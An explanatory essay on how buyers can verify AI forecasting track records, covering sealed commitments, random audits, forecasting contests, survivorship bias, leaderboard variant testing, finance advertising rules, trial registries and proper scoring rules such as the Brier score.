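Sealed forecasts need a further rule, because a developer can fill every slot and then open only the entries that turned out well. One solution is to make developers reveal their forecasts after the deadline for entries but before anyone knows the outcome, when they can't yet tell which ones to hide. This works well for an election next month if the forecast can become public a week before the vote. If a forecast must stay secret until the event, a tool such as tlock, which opens it automatically, is better as long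 as its encryption holds.

Where neither is possible, the rules can give unopened forecasts the worst score. A mediocre score would not be enough of a penalty, as an example with the *Brier score* shows. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, so lower is better. Suppose a developer gives 80% to each of 100 events and 80 of them happen. Each hit scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and each miss scores 0.8² = 0.64, for an average of 0.16.

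| How the rules treat 20 hidden misses | Average score |
|---|---|
| Developer hides nothing | 0.16 |
| Leave them out | 0.04 |
| Score them as coin flips (0.25 each) | 0.082 |
| Give them the worst score (1 each) | 0.232 |

If an unopened forecast is scored as a coin flip, the developer can still halve its score by hiding its misses. Giving unopened forecasts the worst score, 1, removes any gain from hiding, because no opened forecast can score above 1. This rule is hard on an honest developer who loses a salt, but keeping backups can prevent that.

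### Auditing a random sample

Some records contain advice that a developer can't publish, but an auditor can inspect a random sample of the entries instead. Suppose 5% of the entries are bad, for example because the developer can't open them or because they don't match the advice that users received. The chance that 60 randomly chosen entries are all good is 0.95^60, or just under 5%, so an auditor who checks 60 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad entry.

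This holds for a log of ten thousand entries or ten million. But rarer problems need larger samples. If 1% of entries are bad, the auditor must check about 300 for the same assurance. A check of 60 would miss a single doctored entry among 10,000 more than 99% of the time. Random audits are therefore a good way to show that a developer doesn't routinely cheat, but they are likely to miss a single forecast it wanted to hide.

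The auditor has to choose the sample after the developer has committed to the whole log. Otherwise the developer could clean up only the entries it expects to reveal. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking how a company trained an AI model, has the same requirement. NoCherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol* automates this process for any collection of files. The developer submits hashes of the files, a server records the time, and the next random value from the drand network determines which files the developer should reveal. Anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the selection was fair.

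NoCherry's protocol has gaps that a buyer would need to close. Revealing the selected files is optional, so buyers must count a missing file as a bad one. Developers can also commit to the same data again and get a fresh selection. If 5% of entries are bad and the sample size is 60, a dishonest developer would need about 22 attempts on average to get a clean sample, and could then show only that one. Allowing only one commitment per period, recorded in a log that the buyer can see, would prevent this. The protocol also depends on drand, which relies on one of the elliptic curves now under suspicion. Someone who could calculate drand's future values would know in advance which entries the audit would pick.

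Sampling from the log can't uncover advice that was never entered in it. To find missing advice, the auditor needs to start from a record that the developer doesn't write. Zhao gives the hypothetical example of a company that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. The auditor compares the agent's log with the log of the mail gateway, which every such email has to pass through, and with a separate server's record of approvals. For AI advice, users' own copies of the answers could serve as the independent record. If 5% of answers never reached the log, an auditor who looked up 60 randomly chosen answers from users would have the same 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Getting a fair sample of users is harder, because the developer usually has the only list of them.

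### Foresight Arena

Foresight Arena, a forecasting contest for AI agents introduced in April 2026, implements many of these rules in software. It runs on the public blockchain Polygon using *smart contracts*, which are programs that the blockchain's computers run and anyone can inspect. Each round covers about seven yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

1. Before the deadline, each agent commits to one hash that covers the round number, its probabilities for all the questions and a salt.
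2. When the deadline passes, the contest records Polymarket's current prices as the baseline, the forecast to beat.
3. During a fixed window, the agents reveal their probabilities and salts. The contract recomputes each hash to check that it matches.
4. After the window closes, anyone can tell the contract to fetch the outcomes from the system that pays out Polymarket's winning bets. The contract then calculates each agent's Brier score and its *edge*, meaning the baseline's Brier score minus the agent's.

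In Foresight Arena, no organiser has to judge outcomes or add up scores, and a buyer can recalculate everything from public data. The paper says the resulting record "cannot be selectively reported". Its published results come from a simulation, with live results promised for later, so for now Foresight Arena is best judged as a design.

On that basis, the claim is too strong. Anyone with a cryptographic key pair can register an agent, and the limit of one commitment per round applies to each agent, not each developer. Seven questions allow 128 possible answer sheets, so a developer who submits each one through a different agent is certain to have one agent with a perfect round. This would cost at most about 50 cents, since the designers estimate transaction fees of at most $0.004 per agent, and by default a relay service run for the contest pays those fees. Guaranteeing a perfect second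 round as well would require 16,384 agents from the start, so this trick gets expensive quickly, but developers can also run a modest number of different systems and advertise the best one. Each agent's record is public, but nobody can tell which agents belong to the same developer.

Missing reveals are another weak point. The contract calculates scores from revealed forecasts, so an agent that commits a forecast but never reveals it appears to get no score for the round instead of the worst one. This does harm mainly when the agent can learn the outcome before the reveal window closes. The contest picks questions by trading volume and recent price movements, and neither criterion excludes a football match that ends early enough for an agent to see the result before deciding whether to reveal. The unopened commitment stays on the blockchain, so a careful buyer could count the unrevealed rounds,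 but the average score wouldn't include them.

The hash also doesn't cover the agent's identity. Unless the contract rejects duplicates, an unskilled agent could copy a strong competitor's hash before the deadline, wait for the competitor to reveal, then reveal the same numbers and salt as its own. It would earn an identical record without making a forecast. Including the agent's address in the hash would prevent this.

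Finally, a curator still has to choose the questions and supply the baseline prices. The designers describe it as a smart contract, but Polymarket matches orders on its own servers, so a contract can't see the current price unless someone sends it. Choosing questions takes some judgement, because one criterion is that they be "trending". The curator also publishes the summary of each agent's achievements that other services can look up. A dishonest curator couldn't change a committed forecast, but it could make an agent look better by choosing favourable questions or supplying a stale price.

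### Services that sell verified records

Several companies now offer anchored records to operators of AI agents. One of them, AlgoVault, sells trading signals that agents can buy automatically. In *How Merkle anchoring on Base L2 turns a track record into verifiable proof*, it advertises a "win rate" of 90.3% over more than 83,480 calls. AlgoVault hashes its calls in batches, puts each batch's Merkle root on the Base blockchain and offers an inclusion proof for any call.

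These proofs make it hard to rewrite an old call. AlgoVault also says that it commits to every call before the outcome and excludes none afterwards, but an inclusion proof can't confirm either claim. It shows only that a published call was in the batch. To check that AlgoVault published every call in the batch, a buyer would have to get the complete list of calls and rebuild the tree. Because AlgoVault anchors calls in batches, each call waits before it gets an outside date, and a call about the next hour could end before then. Buyers can check this by comparing the blockchain's time for each batch with the time when each call ended.

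The win rate itself may mean very little. AlgoVault counts a call as a win if the price moved in the predicted direction before a set exit. If any movement at any moment counts, predictions made by coin flip would do about as well. A price that moves up or down one step at random each minute has a 90% chance of being above its starting point at some moment during an hour.

Even an honest log doesn't prevent misleading headlines. In a report for the week of April 12, AlgoVault (2026) gave the title "top performer" to an asset whose one-hour calls were right 40 times out of 40. The report covered 3,186 calls with an overall win rate of 91.1%. If those calls fell into about 80 groups of 40, each with the same underlying win rate, about two groups would be perfect by luck.

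In MolTrust's *Output Provenance* (2026), an agent hashes its output, signs it and submits the hash with its stated confidence. MolTrust then anchors the record on the Base blockchain, which gives it an independent date. The agent keeps the text of the prediction, which protects privacy, but MolTrust describes no rule that forces agents to reveal their predictions. Someone later reports whether each prediction was correct, and after ten reports MolTrust calculates a calibration score that contributes to the agent's trust rating.

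An agent could inflate its track record by submitting both "Bayern will win" and "Bayern won't win", each with 87% confidence, and reporting an outcome only for the one that came true. Ten such pairs would give it ten successes and no reported failures. MolTrust could prevent this by requiring agents to name each question publicly, allowing each agent one forecast per question, and scoring every unreported outcome as the worst possible result.

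### Who should run the log

Anyone who runs a log gains some power over it, though each operator leaves buyers with a different problem.

| Who runs the log | What buyers have to trust | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, with outside witnesses | That the developer logs all its advice | Unlogged advice and hidden systems |
| Tournament | The organiser's questions, clock and settlement | Covers contest questions, not customers' own |
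| Auditor | The auditor's competence and independence | Buyers can't repeat the check themselves |
| Public blockchain | That the chain keeps running | One developer can use many accounts, and sealed contents can disappear |

Tournaments probably offer the best evidence now, because the organiser receives each forecast before the outcome and the developer can't remove it. One of them, ForecastBench, collects questions and outcomes every night and draws new rounds of questions from prediction markets and public databases, according to the research group Epoch AI. Since the organiser selects the questions, a developer can't fill the record with easy ones. But someone who wants advice about a lawsuit or a mortgage won't find their question in a tournament.

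Bindschaedler and colleagues see blockchains as worthwhile mainly when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary. A company with one large customer could instead send its signed roots to that customer's auditor. Anchoring doesn't preserve the forecasts themselves. If a developer loses or deletes the files, the blockchain still shows that something existed, but nobody can find out what it was.

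### Private advice

Most AI advice concerns someone's health, money, work or family, so developers can't put it in a public log. European data protection law also gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, which is hard to honor in a log designed to prevent deletion.

The usual compromise is to log a salted hash of each answer and keep the encrypted text elsewhere. Mandato takes this approach with sensitive details, so that an operator can disclose them later without keeping personal data in bulk. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, each entry has its own key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. To erase an entry, the operator destroys the key material needed to decrypt it, leaving a hash that nobody can connect to readable text. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this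 always satisfies the law.

Erasure also lets a developer hide its worst answers by destroying their encryption keys and claiming that users had asked it to. One safeguard would be to log each deletion request with the user's signature, so that an auditor can distinguish users' deletions from the developer's.

Recording outcomes is harder, because the developer rarely learns what happened. If an AI system tells a tenant that they have a 70% chance of winning a dispute with their landlord, the log can preserve that estimate without ever including the result. Asking users to report back would help, but those who won may be more willing to answer. For private advice, a developer today can probably publish no more, realistically, than a list of hashes, the total number of answers and an auditor's findings from a random sample. Those findings would include scores only for cases where the auditor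 could establish the outcome.

### The EU's logging duty

The European Union's AI Act will make some developers keep logs. Zhao quotes Article 12, under which high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The high-risk category includes systems used in recruitment and credit scoring, but it wouldn't normally include a general service that forecasts elections or share prices.

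The duty was due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed it. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. Zhao gives August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and medical devices.

These logs are for tracing faults and monitoring systems in use. Regulators can ask to see them, but the Act doesn't require companies to publish them, record whether the advice turned out to be right, or calculate a score. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering either. The Act generally requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months, so a company could lawfully delete its log of a forecast about 2040 long before anyone could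 check the forecast.

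## How failed systems and bad calls disappear from reported records

A developer whose logs are all accurate can still mislead buyers by keeping several and showing them only one. An old stock-tip fraud works the same way. A fraudster picks a share and writes to 1,024 people, telling half that it will rise in the coming week and half that it will fall. A week later he writes only to the 512 people who received the correct prediction, and splits them in half again. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row, and the fraudster charges that person for the eleventh.

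That person may have checked everything carefully. The letters did arrive before the outcomes, nobody altered them, and someone guessing by coin flip would get all ten right only once in 1,024 attempts. But the victim can't see the other 1,023 people. The illusionist Derren Brown performed a version of this trick in *The System*, a 2008 British television programme. He started with 7,776 people and gave them tips for five horse races with six runners each. One woman received five winners in a row and came to believe he had a method.

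A developer of AI forecasts could do the same with 1,024 bots under separate names, then shut down all but the one with the perfect record. That bot's log would pass every check, with one forecast per question and nothing missing.

*Survivorship bias* is the error of judging a group by its surviving members when the failures are no longer visible. It often results from *cherry-picking*, choosing which results to show after seeing them. This can happen without any intent to deceive. A startup might try 27 sets of instructions for its forecaster, keep the one that scored best, and sincerely believe that it is good.

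### The best of 27 bots with no skill

Suppose none of those 27 versions is any better than the market price. In other words, each has a true edge (the market's Brier score minus its own) of zero. Their measured edges will still differ, because each bot is lucky on some questions and unlucky on others. The standard error is the typical size of this random error. If it is 0.008 for each bot and the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected edge of the best one is

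best edge ≈ 0.008 × m(N)

where m(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 draws this is about 2.0, so the best bot is expected to show an edge of about +0.016 without having any skill.

| Bots tried | Expected edge of the best | Edge needed to pass a corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.013 |
| 5 | +0.009 | +0.019 |
| 27 | +0.016 | +0.023 |
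| 100 | +0.020 | +0.026 |
| 1,000 | +0.026 | +0.031 |

If the startup had run only one bot, +0.016 would be decent evidence of skill, because an unskilled bot would do that well only about 2% of the time. With 27 unskilled bots, the chance that at least one does that well is about 46%.

The last column shows the simplest way to correct for this, the Bonferroni correction. If a buyer accepts a 5% chance of being fooled, each of the N bots has to pass a test that a bot with no skill would pass only 5%/N of the time. To apply the correction, the buyer has to know N. Suppose the startup advertises an edge of +0.018 and says that it tried three versions. The threshold for three is +0.017, so the claim passes. If the startup actually tried 27, the claim fails, but the buyer can't tell from the winning bot's log which number is right.

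Even an honest developer may struggle to say how many bots it tried. It could count only the finished ones, or include every change to the instructions and every version it abandoned after a bad week. It may also have chosen which topics and time periods to report. With 27 bots, four topics and three time periods, it has 324 results to choose from.

Failed tests also go missing from published finance research. In 2016, Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu catalogued 316 factors that researchers had proposed to explain stock returns. They argued that a new factor's estimated effect should be at least three standard errors from zero, instead of the usual two. To set that threshold, they had to estimate how many failed tests had never been published.

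Two things make the inflation smaller than in the table. Bots built on the same AI model tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 of them provide fewer than 27 independent chances to be lucky. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected best edge falls from +0.016 to about +0.011. The bots may also differ in real skill. If their true edges vary as much as the random errors do, about half of the winner's apparent lead over the average is real.

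Buyers can avoid the problem of the unknown N by asking for a new test. The developer publicly names its chosen bot, and only forecasts made after that date count. Selection inflates only the scores used to make the choice, so a bot with no skill has an expected edge of zero on new questions. The test works however many versions the developer tried beforehand, but it fails if the developer can name 27 bots under 27 company names and wait to see which does best.

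### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a chatbot leaderboard now called Arena. Users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings on a scale similar to chess ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. To find models that companies were testing anonymously, they also collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and ten from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard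 for models that handle images. The companies could see their variants' scores and did not have to publish them.

In a small experiment, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

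Arena replied, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. With margins of about 20 points either way, a gap of 17 or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But a company exploits this same random error when it submits many variants and publishes the best. The experiment shows that the error can move a model several places in the ranking, though two copies are too few to measure how much companies gained.

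The main disagreement is over the size of that gain. Singh and colleagues report that testing ten variants adds about 100 points to the best score in their simulation, but elsewhere they give about 50 points for 20 variants. These figures depend on how much they assumed the variants differ, and Arena says they chose that assumption arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. The best-of-N formula gives the same answer if the 50 models are equally good and the standard error is about 5 points. An 11-point gain implies a win rate of only 51.6% against an otherwise equal opponent, but it could still decide which model ranks first when the leaders are close.

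Arena also defended the practice itself. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its statement that "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly," and calls the response disappointing. Arena's statement misses the point, since a company that releases whichever variant scored best will have an inflated score even if Arena publishes only that one. Arena's better argument is that testing helps companies find their best models. Users benefit if the winning variant is really better and the company releases that same variant.

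Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. In its reply, Arena instead promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes after release, if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, applied the rule to every model tested anonymously before its release, but required only "enough fresh votes". A newer version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule and still lets companies test several variants and receive the results privately.

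New votes are a good way to correct lucky scores, for the same reason new questions are. They work best if Arena drops the old votes. If it keeps them in the average, an 11-point gain from 3,000 old votes would still be about 7 points after 2,000 new ones. Even with new votes, readers can't find out how many variants a company tried.

Failures also disappeared from Arena when it dropped models without listing them as retired. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to users, but its official list of retired models included only 47. Arena now says it publicly lists every model it retires from these contests.

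### How many problems OpenAI's model tried

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt. The model therefore made progress on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives OpenAI's figure that 63% of the 372 are complete solutions, which is about 234, or 6% of the problems attempted.

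A correct proof is valid no matter how many other problems the model failed to solve, and a computer can check it. But a forecast can come true by luck, and the only way to judge whether it did is to look at the forecaster's other attempts.

But a mathematician deciding whether to give the model a problem needs to know how often it succeeds, and a list of 372 successes can't show that. Before OpenAI gave a total, outsiders had to guess. In September, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get an earlier set of ten solutions, which would be a success rate of 2%. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. These rates come from different sets of problems, and nobody has confirmed the rumour, but a list of successes alone would be consistent with either rate.

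OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the total. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents the total and estimates of the computing power used as part of an effort at scientific transparency. Readers still rely on the company for the count and the choice of problems. If it had left out problems that looked hopeless, the 9% would overstate a mathematician's chances with a problem of that kind.

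### How much survivorship adds to fund returns

Finance has the best measurements of survivorship bias, because researchers can sometimes find funds that no longer exist in old directories. Edwin Elton, Martin Gruber and Christopher Blake did this in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (1996). They followed all the US stock funds that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later merged into other funds. Funds that disappeared had mostly done badly. Leaving them out raised the average return by about 0.9 percentage points a year.

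Missing funds can also make luck look like lasting skill, as Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann, Roger Ibbotson and Stephen Ross showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (1992). Suppose that no fund manager has any skill. Each year, risky funds gain or lose 20% at random, cautious funds gain or lose 2%, and any fund that loses 20% closes. After two years, the only risky funds left are those that gained 20% twice. Among the survivors, every top fund in the first year was a top fund again in the second, so someone who studied only them might conclude that past returns predict future ones. Brown and his co-authors calculated that a milder version of this effect could explain the evidence then available for such predictability.

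The same could easily happen with AI forecasters. Suppose some bots make bold forecasts far from the market price while others stay close to it, and developers shut down those that do badly. The surviving bold bots will have had several good months in a row. Asking for consistent results wouldn't protect a buyer, because the shutdowns would produce that consistency.

Fund companies deliberately do what the startup with 27 versions did by accident. In *fund incubation*, a company starts several small funds with its own money, waits to see how they perform, and opens some of them to the public. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk. Once open to the public, they attracted more money than other new funds, but their advantage disappeared.

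An article from Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, describes a firm that incubated about a dozen funds. One of them returned 30%, and the firm promoted it heavily. Investors put in more than $2 billion without knowing about the other funds, and later returns were mediocre.

Incubated funds probably don't owe their good returns to luck alone. According to the law review article *Star Creation*, some companies subsidise these funds in ways that end once the public can invest. In 1999 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised Van Kampen over a growth fund that had returned 62% in 1996. More than half of that return came from newly listed shares that Van Kampen could buy at the offering price. The fund was so small that a few such shares greatly raised its return, though they would have made very little difference to a large fund. Similarly, while a bot is building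 its record, AI developers can give it more computing time per question than paying customers will get.

In *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, Shirley and Stark (2016) found that many of the funds that companies opened to the public had done badly in incubation. These underperforming funds tended to be of kinds that attract a lot of money anyway. So a product with a hidden history was not necessarily the best of its group.

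Registration alone didn't prevent this. As Gibson and Finke (2014) explain, a company registers an incubator fund with the SEC when it creates it, but advertises the fund's performance only once it knows the results. The failures are on file, but few investors would know to look for them. Evans found that researchers can easily remove the bias from their data by ignoring young funds, or by ignoring returns from before a fund received its *ticker*, the short code investors use to look up its price. Removing small funds doesn't work. The equivalent for an AI system is to ignore all results from before the public knew the system existed.

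### Rules on advertising investment records

From 1961, an SEC rule limited how investment advisers could advertise their past recommendations. An adviser who advertised profitable ones had to provide, or offer to provide, a list of all recommendations from at least the past year. The list had to include the date of each recommendation, the price at the time and the current price, with a warning that future recommendations might not do as well. A reader who asked for the list could work out the adviser's success rate.

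The SEC's earlier advertising rule addressed advisers who hide bad calls, but it did little about those who hide whole portfolios or closed funds. The SEC replaced it with a broader marketing rule, adopted in December 2020 and enforced from November 2022. An adviser must now present past recommendations in a "fair and balanced" way. If it advertises the results of similar portfolios, it must include all of them, and it can leave some out only if doing so doesn't make the results materially better. For most portfolios it must show returns over one, five and ten years, so that it can't choose a flattering period. It can show hypothetical results, such as backtests, only if it has procedures to ensure that they are relevant to the intended audience.

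Titan, an investment app, was the first company that the SEC charged under the new rule. In 2023, the SEC said that Titan had advertised an annualised return of 2,700% on a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan had calculated this figure by assuming that the results of the first three weeks would continue for a year. It paid more than $1 million to settle, without admitting wrongdoing. Such cases show that the SEC can punish misleading claims after customers have seen them, but not how many such claims the rule has prevented.

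The rule wouldn't cover most AI forecasters, because it applies only to investment advisers that are registered with the SEC or required to be. The Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that US law also exempts publishers who give everyone the same impersonal advice. A company that sells election forecasts can leave out its failed bots without breaking this rule, although general laws against deceptive advertising still apply.

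The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) address hidden portfolios more directly. They are voluntary rules from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. A firm that claims to comply must put every fee-paying portfolio it has discretion over into at least one *composite*, a group of portfolios with the same strategy whose combined return the firm reports. When a client leaves, the portfolio's past results stay in the composite. The firm can't redefine a composite retroactively and must keep closed composites on its list for at least five years.

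Composites work well against best-of-N selection. If the startup had to report the average of its 27 no-skill bots, the expected edge would be zero instead of +0.016. If the bots' errors were independent, the average would also be more precise than a single bot's score, with a standard error of about 0.0015 instead of 0.008.

The GIPS standards let firms leave out portfolios that pay no fee, which can include those they run with their own money to try out a strategy. The standards also recommend an outside check but don't require one, so clients largely have to take a firm's word that it complies. In 2013 the SEC brought a case against ZPR Investment Management, a small firm in Florida that had claimed compliance in magazine advertisements that left out required information.

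### What happened when medical trials had to register

Medicine offers better evidence on whether registration works. Drug companies and researchers used to be able to see a trial's results before deciding whether to publish them. They could also measure many outcomes and emphasise whichever improved. A 1997 US law led to a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. In 2005, leading medical journals began to refuse trials that hadn't been registered before enrolling patients. In each registry entry, researchers have to name the primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment.

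In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later.

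Registration probably explains part of this fall, because researchers could no longer choose their primary outcome after seeing the data. It may not explain all of it, because treatment for heart disease improved over the same decades, so a new drug had less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods and couldn't randomly assign trials to register, so they couldn't fully separate these explanations.

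Many researchers kept switching outcomes even after registering their trials. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues (2009) examined 147 published trials that had been registered properly and found that 31% reported a different primary outcome from the one in the registry. Where they could assess the effect of the switch, it usually produced a statistically significant result. In a project called COMPare, Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. Only nine had reported their outcomes correctly. On average, the papers included 58% of the specified outcomes and about five new ones not declared as additions. The journals published 23 of the team's 58 correction letters.

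Some tr

ial results were never reported at all. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) looked at 4,209 trials whose results had to be posted on ClinicalTrials.gov under US law. About 41% had results posted within the one-year deadline, and 64% had them posted by the time of the study. The government could fine those responsible more than $10,000 a day, but at that point it had never fined anyone.

Even so, DeVito's team could identify and count the missing results because the registry had listed each trial before anyone knew its outcome. Nobody can do the same for AI forecasters that a developer tested privately and abandoned.

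### A registry for AI systems

An AI registry could avoid much of this misreporting, because software can do the reporting. Before a system's first scored forecast, its developer would enter the system's name and version, the questions it will answer, the scoring method and the test's end date. The organiser would then calculate and publish the score, so the developer could not withhold a result or switch from the Brier score to a more flattering measure. A tournament already does most of this and would mainly need to group entries by developer and keep them all on display.

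The registry wouldn't need to include private experiments. A developer could try 1,000 versions on old questions, or on live ones without publishing anything, and register only the best. That would be harmless if the registered version's score started from zero on the day of registration. Buyers should object only if the developer brings earlier results into the record, or registers many systems and hides most of them. This is also a reason to be less strict than Singh and colleagues, who wanted Arena to publish every private score. If Arena discarded all votes from before a model's release, the private scores would matter much less.

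The organiser has to know who is behind the entries to group them, and a cryptographic key doesn't show that. The organiser could ask for a company registration number or a passport, as banks do, and make each developer declare every system it owns or pays for. A cheat could still enter systems through friends or shell companies, but accomplices might talk, and a false declaration could be grounds for a fraud case. Identity checks also exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, so the organiser might let them compete but mark their records as unverified.

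Where identity checks are weak, deposits would help deter mass registration, but they would be less effective against a company with a few dozen serious candidates. An organiser could charge $1,000 for each system and return the money once the full record is public. Running 1,024 bots would then require about $1 million. The 27-bot version would require only $27,000, which a large company could easily afford but which might keep out a student with one good idea. The cheat would also get the money back if all the bots finished the test, losing only the use of it in the meantime.

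The organiser should also keep retired systems in the developer's average, with their scores up to the day they stopped, as under GIPS. Developers replace AI systems much more often than fund companies replace funds, so they often have good reasons to retire one. But a developer can also rename a system after a bad season and start again with a clean record. An average over many old versions can be unfair to a developer whose latest system is much better, so the organiser could show the latest score next to it. The 27-bot startup's leaderboard entry might then read: "Current system +0.016; average of all 27 systems 0.000; 26 retired."

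## Scoring predictions, and who chooses the questions

The simplest way to score a complete record is to count how many predictions came true, but the count means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. If 5% of small companies go bankrupt in a year, a system that always predicts survival is right 95% of the time without doing any research. A rival that advertises "85% correct" for the same companies is therefore less accurate than a system that does no research.

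Counting correct answers also ignores confidence. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, imagine a forecaster who gives a 51% probability to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't. Every forecast is on the correct side of 50%, but the probabilities would be of little use for making decisions.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

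The Brier score takes confidence into account, because it squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Forecasters can't expect to improve it by misstating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. The expected score is

E = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, 0.25 if they say 90%, and 0.30 if they say 100%. A score is called a *proper scoring rule* when forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

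Some natural-looking scores reward exaggeration. If the score were the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, someone who believed an event was 70% likely would expect 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, and lower scores are better. Kučinskas and colleagues, who help run ForecastBench, made a similar mistake with their "Brier Index", defined as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. They first described it as strictly proper, then withdrew the claim in March 2026 after two readers objected. With a single question, the index depends only on the plain gap, so it rewards exaggeration. Their calculations show that this incentive almost disappears with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench uses hundreds.

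The main alternative to the Brier score is the *logarithmic score*, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. The table shows it with the sign reversed, so that lower is better for both scores.

| Forecast for an event that doesn't happen | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
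| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

The choice of scoring rule matters most for rare events. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing and an AI system predicts 0.1%. Its expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than that of a forecaster who predicts 1%, but its expected logarithmic penalty is 25% worse. However, a single forecast of 0% incurs an infinite logarithmic penalty if the event happens, and no later forecasts can offset it. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of human forecasters, used the Brier score partly for this reason. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% were fairly common in its data, and it would have been hard to justify one way of adjusting them over another. The Brier score is probably the better default for AI records too, but a system that advises on rare disasters should report both scores.

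### Calibration and discrimination

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

*Uncertainty* depends only on the questions. If a share s of the events happened, it equals s(1 − s), which is highest when half of them did. To find the other two parts, a scorer groups the forecasts by stated probability. *Calibration error* is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. *Discrimination*, which Murphy called resolution, is the average squared gap between that share and the overall share s. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts.

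The following made-up forecasters each answered the same 100 questions, and 30 of the events happened.

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann says 30% every time | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben says 50% for 50 questions (25 happen) and 10% for the rest (5 happen) | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Cal sorts the questions as Ben does, but says 80% and 10% | 0.21 | 0.045 | 0.04 | 0.215 |

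Ann's forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless, like those of a weather service that forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day in a city where it rains on 30% of days. A developer that advertises good calibration should therefore also have to show discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. This is especially important because a forecaster who knows nothing can pass some calibration tests by choosing forecasts strategically.

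Cal's score is slightly worse than Ann's, although Cal knows more. Someone with Cal's full record could read every 80% as 50% and get forecasts as good as Ben's, but no such adjustment would improve Ann's. The danger is that users will take Cal's numbers literally. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that an overconfident forecaster can still have a good Brier score if it gives much higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Someone weighing a probability against the downsides of acting needs the probability itself to be right, so the calibration error is worth publishing separately.

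### Edge over a baseline

A Brier score of 0.10 could be excellent or poor, depending on how uncertain the questions are. Edge removes this problem by comparing the system's score with a baseline's on the same questions. Suppose the market price implies a 60% chance of an event, the system forecasts 80%, and the event happens. The market's Brier score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and the system's is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, so the edge is 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12.

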